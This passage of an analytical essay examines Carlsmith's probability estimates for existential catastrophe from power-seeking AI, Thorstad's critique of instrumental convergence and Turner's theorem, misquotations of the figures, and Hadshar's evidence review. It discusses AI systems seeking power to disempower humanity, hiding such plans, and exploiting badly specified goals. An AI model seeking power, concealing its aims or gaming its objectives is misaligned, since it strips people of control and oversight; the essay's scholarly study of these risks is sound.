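Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unprecedented events can be useful, including for policy. According to an automated summary posted below the piece, two of her reasons are that forecasts let people track who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they also favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

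A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave a better reply, asking whether uncertainty also counts against their own position. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, and they give no more basis for it than the forecasters give for theirs. In a footnote, they argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This principle concerns when governments may use coercion, and someone who thinks governments must also justify inaction when billions of lives may be at stake will reject it.

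Carlsmith's 5% estimate already includes his guesses about how regulators and companies will respond, and he doesn't say what it would be if they did more or less. So even if the estimate were reliable, a minister couldn't use it to work out what a new law would achieve. Carlsmith calls what to do about the risk "a further question".

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain both their evidence and their process clearly. Carlsmith's report explains its evidence much more clearly than its process.

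### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the argument behind the numbers. The argument relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad separates three versions of this idea:

- Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
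- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He says that the case for catastrophe needs the last version, but the leading arguments support only weaker ones. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system could likewise have slightly wrong goals, such as caring a little too much about people drinking green tea, and still be unwilling to sacrifice humanity for them.

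Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which some people take as formal support for the idea. Roughly, the theorem shows that if you shuffle the values an agent assigns to different outcomes, keeping options open is better than being shut down under most of the shuffled versions. Thorstad objects that this is little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions under which he would prefer a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Carlsmith similarly says that counting the goals that would lead to scheming can't by itself produce a probability.

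One reply is that Carlsmith's argument doesn't require any single system to want control of the world. His fifth premise concerns power-seeking "in aggregate", so it could be true if many systems each took a limited amount of power and together left people with almost none.

Thorstad's evidence from a language model is also weak. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving people tumours for research. The refusal suggests that the model understands what people would want, but it is weaker evidence of what a superintelligent system would do. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason to hide its plans.

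The most important reply in defence of Carlsmith's numbers is that a premise can be unproven without being improbable. He gives the third premise only 40%, so he already thinks it more likely false than true. Thorstad needs a further principle to get from "nobody has established this" to a figure like the 0.1% in his review. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism about arguments for prioritising the far future, he argues that a claim which is strong and implausible at the outset needs extensive argument before anyone gives it a non-trivial probability. A critic answered that people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset. That disagreement may explain much of the gap between 0.1% and 40%, which neither man can close by finding a mistake in the other's arithmetic.

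### What happened when others repeated the numbers

In the abstract of the power-seeking report, Carlsmith calls the credences rough and subjective, and applies the 5% only to a catastrophe "of this kind" by 2070. He doesn't mention there that the figure is a lower bound or that it varied with his mood.

*Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that advanced AI has a roughly 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, and that Carlsmith later raised his estimate above 10%. His estimate covers the risk from one kind of power-seeking, but the summary applies it to advanced AI in general. The sentences with the figures don't call them subjective or a lower bound. An academic overview of arguments about AI catastrophe broadens the claim in the same way when it cites the higher figure, though it also warns that there is little consensus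 about the probability.

An AI-generated abstract of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* concludes, without giving a number, that the probability is "currently low" but high enough for serious concern. Carlsmith called it "disturbingly substantive", but a reader who saw only "low" might reasonably guess 0.1%. That mistake supports his view that words alone communicate such estimates badly.

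Readers can misstate the individual premises too. In an online discussion, a critic said the 5% assumed only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, and another reader corrected him by quoting the report. The 80% is the chance that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, and Carlsmith says people might build them without strong incentives.

Thorstad's 2026 paper reproduces all six premises but leaves out the credences. He notes in a footnote that he also removed the conditions linking each premise to the ones before it. This does no harm in his paper, but a reader who put Carlsmith's numbers back would misread them. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise 65% on the assumption that the first three were true. Without that assumption, his numbers imply about 14%, plus whatever chance he would give to the fourth premise being true and an earlier one false.

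### A review without probabilities

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same argument without giving a probability for any step. She drew on published research, interviews with six AI researchers and a database of examples. An appendix matches her claims to Carlsmith's premises but omits his credences. The table adds them for comparison.

| Carlsmith's premise | His credence | Hadshar's verdict on the evidence in 2023 |
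|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | Outside the main review |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | No matching claim |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | Strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but unclear whether this will be extreme enough; more speculative evidence that they learn the wrong goals |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | Strong conceptual arguments, weak empirical evidence |
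| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | Outside the review |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | Outside the review |

Hadshar's wording has the clear advantage of separating the theoretical case for power-seeking, which she judges strong, from the observed evidence, which she judges weak. Carlsmith's 65% combines everything he considered. Hadshar counts Turner's theorem as part of the theoretical case, so a reader persuaded by Thorstad's criticism of the theorem knows to revise that part of her verdict.

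Her overall conclusion is harder to use. She writes that the evidence so far gives little basis for being "extremely confident" either that the risk is large or that there is no risk at all. In the executive summary, she writes "very confident" instead. Many people would take "very" to mean about 90% and "extremely" to mean 99% or more, but she doesn't say whether she intended a difference. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 60% could both accept either version.

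One of the researchers she interviewed, Victoria Krakovna, did offer numbers, but they described how she weighted the evidence, not the risk. She put theoretical arguments at perhaps 60% and empirical examples at 40%, and added that she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit".
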